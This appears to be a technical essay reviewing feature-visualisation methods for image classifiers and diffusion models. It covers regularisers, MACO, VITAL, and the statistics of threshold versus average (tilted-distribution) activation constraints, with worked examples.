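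Nguyen and colleagues took the coherent images as evidence that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects. That conclusion needs care because the mean image supplies a layout and the centre-weighted search supplies a single object. In a later survey, they were more cautious, asking whether networks learned whole objects or only local parts. They also warned that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a visible feature came from the prior, the network or both.

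Improving the image can also lower its score for the target class. Some of the "grocery store" images from the 2016 work got a higher confidence for "custard apple" or "fig" than for "grocery store". Photographs of grocery stores contain rows of fruit, so these images reasonably show one aspect of the class, but an unrestricted search would surely have put "grocery store" first.

### Should legibility decide?

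There are many regularisers, each with adjustable settings, and researchers usually choose among them by looking at the results. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects that regularisation is a "pre-interpretation", because it expresses the network's state in terms of natural images before any viewer has seen the result. What a unit detects may have no counterpart among the things people recognise, and a single legible picture hides that. He suggests showing many images instead of one, but doesn't claim that this solves the problem in general.

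An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems compares feature visualisation to changing a statistical analysis until the result is significant, which doesn't test the hypothesis. People adjust the pixels to raise the score, and they also adjust the method, keeping the changes that make the images more intelligible. If they discard every method that gives unreadable images, readable images can't show that networks learn readable features.

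The reply is that an explanation has to be legible. Nguyen and colleagues start from the point that an image nobody can interpret tells us little about what a unit is for. The unregularised image is also not a neutral record of the unit's behaviour, because it can contain accidental patterns. The essay itself defends feature visualisation as exploratory research that can suggest what a unit does when nobody yet has a clear hypothesis.

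Both sides can be right, because legibility is a reasonable requirement for an explanation but poor evidence that the explanation is true. A smoothness penalty would make the image of almost any unit easier to look at, including a unit that detects only fine texture. If researchers fixed the regulariser and λ before seeing any images, and used the same ones for every unit, they would have much less freedom to select settings that produce legible images, but the regulariser would still affect how the images look.

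Zhou and colleagues require images to activate the unit and define interpretability as closeness to the natural image distribution p, measured by KL divergence. This standard does not depend on whether a picture matches what a researcher hoped to see. It still assumes that people understand images better the more natural they are, and applying it requires a good model of p.

### Current use

Hand-made regularisers remain in ordinary use, including with sparse autoencoders. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, explains sparse-autoencoder features of an image classifier by maximising

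φ(x) − λ₁ × (squared pixel norm) − λ₂ × (total variation penalty)

where φ(x) is the feature's score. At every step the method also adds a grey border 16 pixels wide, shifts the image by up to 8 pixels, and rescales, rotates and crops it. For one feature the search begins with noise, passes through circular shapes and ends with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

Flovik had already identified this feature as the dominant one for the "golf ball" class, so anyone would have expected a golf ball. Other experiments in the paper test features without relying on an optimised image. For example, weakening the classifier's use of its main "church" feature reduced its accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. This shows that the classifier depended on the feature, something no optimised image could show.

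Images made with hand-made regularisers don't always show what the researcher hopes to see. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions in a network's activations that are meant to represent concepts such as "car". They found each direction by training a simple classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it. They then visualised the directions using the default random rotations, rescaling and cropping in a software package based on Olah and colleagues' 2017 method.

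The "car" image contained road and vegetation. A second "car" direction, trained to match the outlines of cars, gave an image with less road. The photographs that best matched each direction differed in the same way, so the road was probably not an artefact of the regulariser. Here the optimised images helped to show that the first direction mistakenly represented the surroundings of cars as well as cars.

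Zhou and colleagues list "regularization artifact" among the biases of activation maximisation in their 2026 classification of methods. They apply the label to the whole family, including MACO and VITAL, two newer methods that match statistics from real photographs instead of relying only on hand-made rules.

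## Does matching the statistics of natural images remove the artefacts?

A hand-made regulariser is a guess about what photographs are like. Researchers can instead measure photographs, or train a network on them, and make the optimised image match the result. This usually makes the images easier to recognise, but it doesn't make them typical photographs, because an image can match photographs in every property researchers measured and still differ in others.

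The search makes this problem worse because it looks for the highest-scoring image among those that pass the test. If differing from photographs in some unmeasured respect raises the score, the search will tend to favour images that differ in that way. So for each method we need to know which regularities it matches and which it leaves unconstrained.

### Searching the inputs of an image generator

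*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) replaced most of the hand-made rules with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so it can only reach pictures the generator can produce.

Their generator had learned to run the CaffeNet classifier backwards. Given the activations that a photograph produces in fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet, it had to rebuild the photograph. Its training had three aims: the picture should resemble the original photograph, it should produce similar activations, and a third network should be unable to tell it from a photograph. The search then works like this:

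1. Feed a code y to the generator G, which draws the picture G(y).
2. Run the network under study on the picture and compute how the unit's score changes with each entry of the code.
3. Adjust the code to raise s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.
4. Clip each entry to between 0 and 3σ, where σ describes how much that entry varies across real photographs, and repeat.

The images had much more natural colours and textures than earlier ones, and many showed a single coherent object. Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye, and they chose the step size, the number of steps and λ by which values gave the best-looking images. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers still produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each entry in such a code controls only a small area, so nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. An entry in fc6, by contrast,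 affects the whole picture.

The generator captures many regularities of photographs at once, but it doesn't supply a probability for each picture. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it has no implicit density and no natural way to draw samples. The clipping limits each entry of the code separately and ignores which entries are large together. Only the small penalty on ‖y‖ discourages the search from pushing many entries to their limits at once, even if no photograph has a code like that. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly.

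### What did the generator contribute?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the optimised image for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit is more likely to respond to grass, since the search built the image from scratch. But the generator also learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it might add grass even if the unit did not respond to it.

They tested how far the generator determines the result by training three networks on 2,000 classes each, half with normal ImageNet photographs and half with altered versions. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. They then visualised all the classes with the same generator. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for the normal classes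 were often coherent and sharp.

The generator therefore doesn't force every picture to look normal. However, these networks had to distinguish normal birds from blurred birds, so responding to blur was useful for their task. The experiment shows that the generator can produce something unusual when that increases the unit's activation, but not what it produces when the unit's activation is unaffected, which is the concern about the grass.

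In another of their experiments, a network trained on 10% of ImageNet, with a validation accuracy of 20.2%, gave worse images than one trained on all of it, with 57.4%. Both used the same generator, so the network under study must also affect image quality. But the images also got worse when the network's architecture differed from CaffeNet's, and ResNet's were worse than GoogLeNet's. This may be because the generator suits CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, a poor image from a ResNet unit is weak evidence that the unit detects something vague.

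### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, avoided image generators because they make the two contributions hard to separate. They first examined the Fourier method that Olah and colleagues popularised, and found that its images for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images for older networks such as VGG did not have this excess, which suggests that favouring low frequencies during the search is not enough for newer models.

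Their method, MACO, also works with the waves that make up an image. Each wave has a magnitude (its amplitude) and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

1. Compute the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, and average them to get r. This step is needed only once.
2. Build an image from r and the current phases φ, using the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹.
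3. Add slight random noise to the image, cut out a random region (about 25% of the image on average) and enlarge it.
4. Change the phases in the direction that raises the unit's score on the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 256 steps.

In symbols, where τ stands for the random noise and cropping:

φ* = argmax over φ of the average over τ of s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))

An optional mask then hides the parts of the image that had little influence on the score during the search.

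Fel and colleagues evaluated 500 optimised images of output classes with three measures. Their plausibility score is the distance, in a network's internal activations, from an optimised image to the nearest photograph of its class. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the set of optimised images with a set of photographs, using another network's features. Lower scores are better on both measures. To measure transferability, they counted how often each of six other classifiers assigned the images to the intended class, and the last column shows the average of those six figures.

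| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.68 | 81% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.25 | 40% |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.66 | 91% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.15 | 38% |

MACO also had better plausibility and FID than a method that optimised pixels directly. Its transferability was much better, meaning that other classifiers recognised far more of its images. As a set, though, the images were only slightly closer to photographs, with an FID 2% to 8% lower than the Fourier method's.

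Natural magnitudes don't fully account for these gains. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one at a time on FlexiViT. Their figures are on a different scale from those in the table, so they can only be compared with each other. Without noise, cropping or the mask, MACO had an FID of 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its random transformations. MACO's plausibility score was slightly better, at 707.3 against 735.9. Restoring the noise and cropping lowered MACO's FID to 208.1, well below the 259.0 of the full Fourier method. So natural magnitudes seem to help mainly in combination with random transformations, which are hand-made regularisers. The transformations also lowered the class score from 11.7 to about 5.

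### A natural spectrum with an unnatural arrangement

A row of four pixels shows how little the magnitudes determine. Measure brightness from mid-grey, so that negative values are dark, and compare these two rows:

(1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, −½, ½)

The first row has a single bright spot on grey, and the second is bright with one dark pixel. Their waves have exactly the same magnitudes and differ only in phase. Similarly, if we replaced a photograph's phases with random ones, it would keep its spectrum but look like clouds, like samples from the prior implied by the smoothness penalty.

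Fel and colleagues optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. But this also means that a natural spectrum guarantees little, because MACO fixes the part of the image that matters less for recognition and doesn't require the phases to be natural. For example, an image could contain twenty dog snouts and still have the right magnitudes.

Even the magnitudes differ from those of a typical photograph. MACO gives every image the average magnitudes, which probably no single photograph has. A photograph of a picket fence, for example, has a strong wave at the spacing of the slats that most other photographs lack. Averaging the magnitudes also understates the average power of a wave, because power is magnitude squared. If a wave has magnitude 1 in one photograph and 3 in another, the average magnitude of 2 gives a power of 4, but the average power is 5.

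The fixed magnitudes can also hide what a unit detects. For a unit that responds to fences, MACO can rearrange the waves but can't strengthen the one the unit responds to most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. Such an image would score worse on their measures.

MACO's images helped people predict what would activate a unit in an experiment with 174 participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high for people who had seen unmasked MACO images of the unit as for people who had seen none. Images from the Fourier method gave no significant improvement. All the units were output classes, such as "broccoli"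 and "peacock", so participants could do well by recognising the class in the optimised image and checking which copy still showed it, even if the optimised image didn't look like a typical natural image.

### VITAL: matching what happens inside the network

Repeated snouts would be easier to detect inside the network, where a channel that responds to snouts would be active in far too many places. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use this idea in *VITAL*. They optimise an image to match the distribution of each channel's activations in 50 reference images. For an output class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

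The loss compares sorted values. Suppose a channel has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) at three positions in the optimised image. Sorting its values in each reference photograph and averaging over the photographs gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. VITAL assigns these averages by rank, so the largest goes where the image already has its largest value. The target is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and the loss for the channel is the mean squared difference:

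(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.047

VITAL sums these losses over the channels of several layers and changes the image to reduce the total. It also shifts the image randomly and adds weak penalties on total variation and the pixel norm, so some hand-designed regularisation remains.

For an output class, VITAL's loss doesn't include the unit's score, so the unit affects the image only through the choice of reference photographs. VITAL therefore fits only loosely in the activation-maximisation family, where Zhou and colleagues place it, although it still presents one optimised image instead of a random draw.

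Leaving out the score brings back the ambiguity of top-scoring photographs, such as the bird on a branch. If a network recognised school buses only by their colour, VITAL could still draw wheels and windows, as long as some of the matched layers responded to them. Görgün and colleagues address this for units inside the network by multiplying each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit. For the mushroom class "agaric", this reduced the image to the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

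### How natural are VITAL's images?

Görgün and colleagues compared several methods on the classes of a ResNet50. One was DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches feature statistics but maximises the class score as well. They checked whether the ResNet50 gave each image the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, did the same.

| Images | Correct according to ResNet50 | FID | Correct according to CLIP |
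|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | – | 69.11% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as photographs. VITAL's low FID is less impressive, because it was calculated with features of the ResNet50, the same network whose features VITAL adjusted its images to match. DeepInversion had an even lower FID, yet CLIP recognised less than half as many of its images. So a set of images can be statistically close to photographs in one network's features and still be hard for another network to recognise.

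The figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The ResNet50 here recognised only 29% of the images optimised for it, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images optimised for their ResNetV2. The two groups used different versions of the network, different code and different image sizes. MACO's performance evidently depends a good deal on such details, so the size of VITAL's lead over MACO is uncertain.

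In a study with 58 volunteers, VITAL's images also got roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as those of other methods, both for matching a class name and for matching photographs that activated an inner unit. When volunteers had to say what an image showed without any hint, their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class.

In a further study, 42 people did the task with covered photographs. For inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. These figures need a baseline, but Görgün and colleagues report no group that worked without visualisations. In a pilot study by Fel and colleagues, people without visualisations were right 83% of the time, though that study covered the photographs in a way that made the task easier.

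VITAL penalises an excess of snouts but constrains their positions much less. Its loss compares each channel's sorted values, so a channel with the right values in the wrong places still has zero loss. Later layers restrict the arrangement somewhat, because their channels respond to larger areas. But the loss treats each channel separately, so it doesn't directly measure whether eyes and fur appear together. Görgün and colleagues report failures that fit this explanation. Their Persian cat had an unrealistic structure, which they attribute to local detail lost through distribution matching, and complex scenes such as an ambulance were hard to interpret.

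VITAL's target, like MACO's, is an average. Sorting the activations of 50 photographs and averaging them gives a profile that may not match any of the 50. In a two-dimensional map of the network's features for five dog breeds, VITAL's images fell at the centres of the clusters of photographs. Such maps distort distances, but we would expect this result from matching an average. An image at the centre may summarise a breed well without resembling any particular photograph of it.

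### Extending the method to diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it over many time-steps. A latent diffusion model does this in a compressed representation, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied feature visualisation to one layer of such a model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the network under study was itself the image generator. They visualised both single channels and sparse-autoencoder features.

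Latent visualisation by optimisation first finds up to three time-steps at which a unit is most often among the strongest. It then generates a starting image by steering, which means adding the unit's direction to the model's activations during generation. Finally, it changes that image's latent for 100 steps to raise the unit's score at the chosen time-step.

This needed a lot of regularisation. Without the steered starting image, every unit they tested gave high-frequency noise. They filtered high frequencies out of the gradient, applied small random shifts, rotations and rescaling, and for single channels added blurring and a total variation penalty. They also designed two penalties for a latent z, whose values normally resemble draws from a standard normal distribution:

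R_range = mean of max(|z| − 3, 0)²

R_moment = |mean of z| + |standard deviation of z − 1|

The range penalty discourages latent values that were rare in the decoder's training and that produce oversaturated images. The moment penalty, used only for sparse-autoencoder features, keeps the average and spread of the values normal. Neither penalty depends on how the values are arranged, so a latent with +1 throughout its left half and −1 throughout its right half is not penalised, though hardly any photograph would produce it.

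Even with all these measures, visible high-frequency artefacts returned in runs of 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the usual step sizes. Stopping after 100 steps was therefore also part of the regularisation, and the legible images are not the ones that score highest on the objective.

Images optimised for single channels mostly mixed subjects, such as eyes, paws and feathers, while those for many sparse-autoencoder features showed recognisable subjects, including roses and human figures. The images for feature 9984 had strokes running from top left to bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activated it had little in common except a diagonal composition, which would have been easy to miss without the optimised images. The steered starting images showed no consistent diagonal, so the pattern probably came from the search.

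The evidence is nonetheless thin. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye, on one layer of one model. They describe their scope as the first 30 channels and features, but their main examples are features 9984 and 10331, and it's unclear how they chose these two. They also used different regularisers for channels and features, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference in legibility.

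A regulariser's effect can be hard to judge. With weak regularisation, optimising feature 14 produced a muddy texture that looked like a crowd. Stronger random transformations produced cables instead, and so did the moment penalty. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the regularisers helped the search escape a poor local maximum. The images that normally activate the feature also contain cable-like structures, which supports this explanation. Without those images, it would have been impossible to tell whether the cables came from the unit or the regulariser.

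The scores also went far beyond their normal range. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, although its maximum in ordinary use was 3 to 4. One of the single channels reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the channel's high score to an adversarial maximum, but treat the feature's high score as support for their interpretation. Both scores are about three times the normal maximum, so the scores alone can't justify interpreting them differently.

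## Does it matter whether activation is required of every image or only on average?

Most of the methods so far try to maximise one image's score. We can instead fix a level of activation, m, and look for the distribution of images that reaches it while differing as little as possible from the natural image distribution p. Zhou and colleagues take this approach to explaining a unit. They minimise KL(q‖p), where q is the distribution of images a viewer sees, and compare two ways of requiring activation.

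A threshold constraint requires every image drawn from q to score above m. An average constraint only requires the scores to average at least m, so some images can score below m if others score far enough above it. Zhou and colleagues prefer the average constraint and claim that thresholds introduce three biases. This matters in ordinary practice because anyone who looks at the top-scoring photographs in a dataset is applying a threshold, even without choosing a value for m.

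### The closest distribution under each constraint

Under a threshold constraint, the closest distribution to p is p with everything at or below m removed:

p_m(x) = p(x) / P(s > m) if s(x) > m, and 0 otherwise

P(s > m) is the share of natural images that score above m. On the images that remain, p_m is p multiplied by a constant, so for any q that satisfies the constraint

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_m) − log P(s > m)

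The last term doesn't depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p_m. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −log P(s > m), which grows as images above the threshold become rarer.

Under an average constraint, the closest distribution is the tilted distribution:

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over p, and makes the total probability 1. Tilting excludes no image. It multiplies an image's weight by e^β for every extra point of score. With β = 0 it gives back p, and the average score rises as β increases, so a simple numerical search finds the β that gives an average of m. (If natural images already average m or more, p itself satisfies the constraint.)

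The proof is again one line of algebra. The logarithm of q_β(x)/p(x) is βs(x) − log Z(β), so for any q

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average score under q) − log Z(β)

If the average score is at least m, the right-hand side is at least βm − log Z(β). Only the tilted distribution whose average score is exactly m reaches this lower bound.

For example, let p be the distribution over sequences of 1,000 tosses of the fair coin from earlier, and let the score be the number of heads. With β = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, each head multiplies a sequence's weight by 1.5. The tilted distribution is then exactly that of the 60% coin, which averages 600 heads at a divergence of 20 nats. Using a threshold would instead mean tossing the fair coin and discarding every sequence with too few heads.

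Statisticians studied these problems long before anyone applied them to vision models. Csiszar's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975) covers the general case, in which several quantities must have given averages. If multiplying p by the exponential of a weighted sum of the quantities yields a distribution with those averages, it is the closest such distribution to p. Csiszar attributes earlier versions of the result to Kullback and notes that physicists meet the same problem when they maximise entropy.

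The average constraint amounts to a threshold on the average score of a large batch instead of on each image's score. Suppose we draw a large batch of independent images from p and keep it only if its average score exceeds m. A theorem in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987) implies that the distribution of any one image in a surviving batch approaches the tilted distribution as the batch grows. Similarly, if we keep only the runs of 1,000 fair coin tosses that have at least 600 heads, the first few tosses of those runs behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

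### A worked case with normal scores

Suppose a unit's scores on natural images follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 keeps about one image in 44, and the images it keeps have an average score of 2.37.

For a fair comparison, the tilted distribution should also average 2.37. Tilting normal scores by β moves the bell curve up by β without changing its width, so β must be 2.37. The figures below follow from formulas that Zhou and colleagues derive for normal scores and from the properties of the normal distribution.

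| | Threshold at 2 | Tilt with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Range that holds the middle 95% of scores | 2.01 to 3.25 | 0.41 to 4.33 |
| Images scoring below 2 | 0% | 35% |
| Of the images above 2, share scoring below 2.05 | 11.3% | 2.9% |
| KL divergence from p | 3.78 nats | 2.82 nats |
| Total variation distance moved per unit of average score | 2.68 | 0.40 |

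Zhou and colleagues' three claims concern the last three rows.

### Crowding just above the cut-off

Half the images that pass the threshold have scores below about 2.28. Images become rapidly rarer as the score increases, so most that pass do so narrowly.

The hazard rate measures this crowding:

h(m) = f(m) / P(s > m)

where f is the probability density of the scores. The name comes from survival statistics, where it is the risk of dying now among people who are still alive. Multiplied by a small margin δ, it gives approximately the share of selected images that score within δ of the cut-off. Here it is 0.054/0.0228, or about 2.37. Zhou and colleagues prove that tilting never raises the hazard rate at a given cut-off, and it normally lowers it, because it gives higher scores more weight.

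Crowding may not be a bias, though. Most natural images that score above 2 score only just above 2, so the selection represents them correctly. It would mislead someone who took the images as examples of very strong activation. The comparison also leaves out the 35% of tilted images that score below 2, and a viewer who objects to images that barely pass the threshold may object more to these.

### Sensitivity to the cut-off

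If the cut-off rises from 2 to 2.05, 11% of the selected images drop out. Zhou and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from the old selection to the new one is infinite, however small the increase, because the old selection contains images that are impossible under the new one. The tilted distribution changes smoothly with β, and its divergence shrinks to zero as the change in β does.

The infinite divergence overstates the problem. In the other direction, from the new selection to the old one, the divergence is only 0.12 nats. The total variation distance gives a fairer comparison because it is finite and the same in both directions. By this measure, raising the average score by 0.01 moves the threshold distribution by about 0.027 and the tilted distribution by about 0.004. The gap widens at higher levels. With a cut-off of 4, the threshold distribution moves by 4.43 per unit of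 average score, while the tilted distribution still moves by 0.40. Zhou and colleagues prove that the threshold distribution moves faster for normal scores with any cut-off of zero or more, but not for every distribution of scores.

They also argue that a slight change of threshold can replace many of the images and make a feature appear to mean something different. But raising the threshold only removes the lowest-scoring images. The apparent meaning would change only if the images near the threshold showed something different from those above it. That may be true of some units, but the theorem can't establish it.

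### Distance from natural images

At the same average score, the threshold distribution is 3.78 nats from p and the tilted distribution is 2.82 nats away. Zhou and colleagues call this difference the interpretability gap, because they define interpretability as closeness to p. They prove that the threshold distribution is never closer to p than the tilted distribution with the same average score.

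The tilted distribution is defined as the closest distribution to p among all those with at least a given average score. The threshold distribution is one of those, so it cannot be closer to p than the tilted distribution is. This theorem follows from the definition, so it is not evidence that people understand tilted samples better.

The gap of 0.967 nats is the divergence from the threshold distribution to the tilted one. Csiszar shows that divergences under average constraints obey an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. The divergence from the threshold distribution to p equals its divergence to the tilted distribution plus the tilted distribution's divergence to p, which here gives 3.783 = 0.967 + 2.816.

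Both constraints only change how often each natural image appears, so a larger divergence doesn't mean that the individual images look less natural. If p consists of photographs, every image above the threshold is still a photograph, whereas an optimised image may resemble no photograph. The threshold only makes the mix of photographs less ordinary. Calling this mix less interpretable assumes that people learn more about a unit from a more ordinary mix, which is plausible but needs testing with people.

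### An experiment with four clusters

Zhou and colleagues tested the three claims on points in a plane, where they could calculate everything directly. Their p consists of four equal round clusters centred at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), each with a standard deviation of 0.8. A point's score depends only on its direction θ from the origin:

s = 4 [1 − cos(θ − 45°)]

The score is 0 towards the upper right, 8 towards the lower left and 4 in the two directions halfway between. The average over p is also 4. For target averages of 5, 6 and 7, they adjusted the cut-off and β until both distributions had the required average.

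In the table, crowding is the share of points above the cut-off that score within 0.05 of it. Sensitivity is how far the distribution moves, in total variation distance, when the target average rises by 0.08.

| Average score | Constraint | Crowding | Total variation distance from p | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Average | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
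| 6 | Threshold | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Average | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Average | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

The average constraint does better in every comparison, but at the lowest level crowding hardly differs (0.0103 against 0.0101). Even at the highest level, less than 2% of the points above the cut-off are within 0.05 of it, compared with 11% for normal scores. The share is small because a quarter of p lies in the lower-left cluster, where scores are close to the maximum of 8. Scores therefore pile up at the top of the range instead of thinning out as normal scores do.

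These thresholds are also mild. The total variation distance between p and a threshold distribution equals the share of p that the threshold discards, so the three cut-offs discard 20%, 42% and 62% of the points. A researcher who looks at a few top images from a large dataset discards more than 99.99% of it. The experiment agrees with the theory but gives little evidence of how severe the biases are at that extreme. Zhou and colleagues measured crowding and sensitivity only in this setting, not on photographs.

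### Averages can include inactive images

A normal distribution is a poor model of a sparse-autoencoder feature's scores, because the autoencoder sets most entries to zero. For one feature that Zhou and colleagues studied, 2,000 images generated without guidance towards the feature had an average score of about 0.001. With guidance, the averages ranged from 6 to 16.

With scores like these, the average constraint has a weakness that doesn't appear when scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 99% of images score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Any threshold from 0 up to just below 10 selects only images that activate the feature. An average constraint of 5 gives a tilted distribution in which half the images score 10 and half score 0. Its divergence from p is small, but half the images the viewer sees are unrelated to the feature.

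A higher target reduces the problem. With a target of 9.9, only 1% of the images would be inactive. In their main comparison of methods, Zhou and colleagues set the target at the level of the four top-scoring ImageNet photographs, which allows far fewer inactive images than a moderate target would. As the target approaches the highest score any image can reach, both constraints leave only images close to that maximum, so the choice between them stops mattering. Zhou and colleagues therefore class activation maximisation, which keeps a single best image, as an extreme threshold constraint.

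### Top-scoring photographs

Choosing the K highest-scoring photographs from a dataset imposes a threshold m, equal to the highest score among the photographs left out. Once the researcher sets K, the dataset determines m.

If scores are normally distributed, the cut-off for the top nine of 1.3 million photographs is about 4.35, and about half of the nine would score below 4.50. For the top nine of 13,000 photographs, the cut-off is about 3.20. Two researchers who both report "the top nine images" may therefore be describing quite different levels of activation.

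Zhou and colleagues say that threshold methods tend to pick "just-barely-activated" examples. That description fits a low cut-off, but it fits the top nine photographs poorly. They do cluster near the cut-off, but the cut-off is extreme because these photographs activate the unit more than any others in the dataset. The concern about sensitivity is also weaker here, since going from nine photographs to eight removes only one. A different dataset would supply nine different photographs, but random draws from a tilted distribution would also differ each time.

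A more serious limitation is that nine photographs out of 1.3 million can't show what the unit does at ordinary levels of activation. The tilted distribution covers a wider range of scores. In principle, we could apply it to a dataset by drawing photographs at random, each with probability proportional to exp(βs(x)).

This works only while β is moderate, because with a large β, reweighting a finite dataset again amounts to picking the highest-scoring images. Suppose three photographs score 10, 9 and 5. With β = 1, their shares of the weight are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With β = 5, the best photograph has more than 99%. Zhou and colleagues call this "winner-takes-most" behaviour and prove that, as β grows, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring photograph, or is split equally between those tied for first place.

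If scores are normally distributed, a common rule of thumb for weighted samples implies that n reweighted photographs are worth about n/exp(β²) ordinary draws. At an average score of 2.37, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs is still worth about 4,700 draws, which is plenty. To match the average of the top nine, about 4.56, exp(β²) would have to be around a billion. That is far more than the number of photographs, so a handful of them would take nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate new images from an approximate model of p instead of relying on a fixed collection.

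### The tennis court and the tennis ball

One example from Zhou and colleagues shows what a viewer can miss by looking only at the highest scores. They studied a feature of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, that was found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They generated images that activated the feature to different degrees and arranged them by score.

At lower scores, the images mostly showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. As the score rose, a tennis ball appeared and came to dominate the images, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring images would probably call this a tennis-ball feature and miss that court-like scenes also activate it.

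This is a single case, which Zhou and colleagues present as illustrative. The images come from a generator, which may have added some of the scenery itself, as with the grass around lawn mowers. The lower-scoring images could mean either that the feature responds to both courts and balls, or that it responds mainly to balls and only weakly to things that resemble parts of them.

The example is better evidence for looking at several levels of activation than for the average constraint in particular. A tilted distribution with a high enough average would also consist mostly of images with balls, and a low enough threshold would include the courts again. Photographs sampled from several score ranges could show the same change without any tilting.

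## Why is the single best image atypical even under a good model of natural images?

Suppose a perfect model of the natural image distribution p replaced the hand-made regulariser. The search would then maximise βs(x) + log p(x), where β sets the weight of the score s(x). The result would be the mode of the tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)). No regularisation artefacts would remain, because the implied prior would be p itself.

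Even with a good model of natural images, the typical-set mismatch would remain because the optimised image would still be a mode. Zhou and colleagues prove how unrepresentative a mode can be for a Gaussian distribution, but photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so we also need evidence from models of real images.

### Shrinking a distribution to a point

A search returns one image, while a distribution covers many. Zhou and colleagues connect the two with a family of densities:

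π_k(x) ∝ exp(k[s(x) − λR(x)])

(They write β for k, but this multiplier has a different effect from the β of the tilted distribution.) Suppose the objective s − λR is 0.1 higher for one image than for another. The first image then has about 1.1 times the density of the second at k = 1, about 22,000 times at k = 100, and about 10⁴³ times at k = 1,000. As k grows, the probability concentrates around the image with the highest objective. If only one image reaches the maximum, the image that activation maximisation looks for has all the probability in the limit.

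In the tilted distribution, β multiplies only the score, so raising it gives the unit more weight but leaves p unchanged. The factor k multiplies both the score and the penalty. When the penalty is −log p, this raises p to the power k, so increasing k gradually removes the ordinary variation between photographs.

### Why samples avoid the mode

The standard example is a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, where each coordinate is drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, which is therefore the mode. A sample's squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it averages d, and the length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 however large d is, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around the mode.

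The single best image is atypical for the same reason that the coin never lands heads 1,000 times in a row. The density is highest at the mode, but the region around the mode has very little volume. Halving the radius of a ball around the mode from √d to √d/2 divides its volume by 2^d, while the density at the mode is only e^(d/2), or about 1.65^d, times the density at radius √d. The smaller ball therefore has at most (1.65/2)^d of the larger ball's probability, and this fraction shrinks rapidly as d increases.

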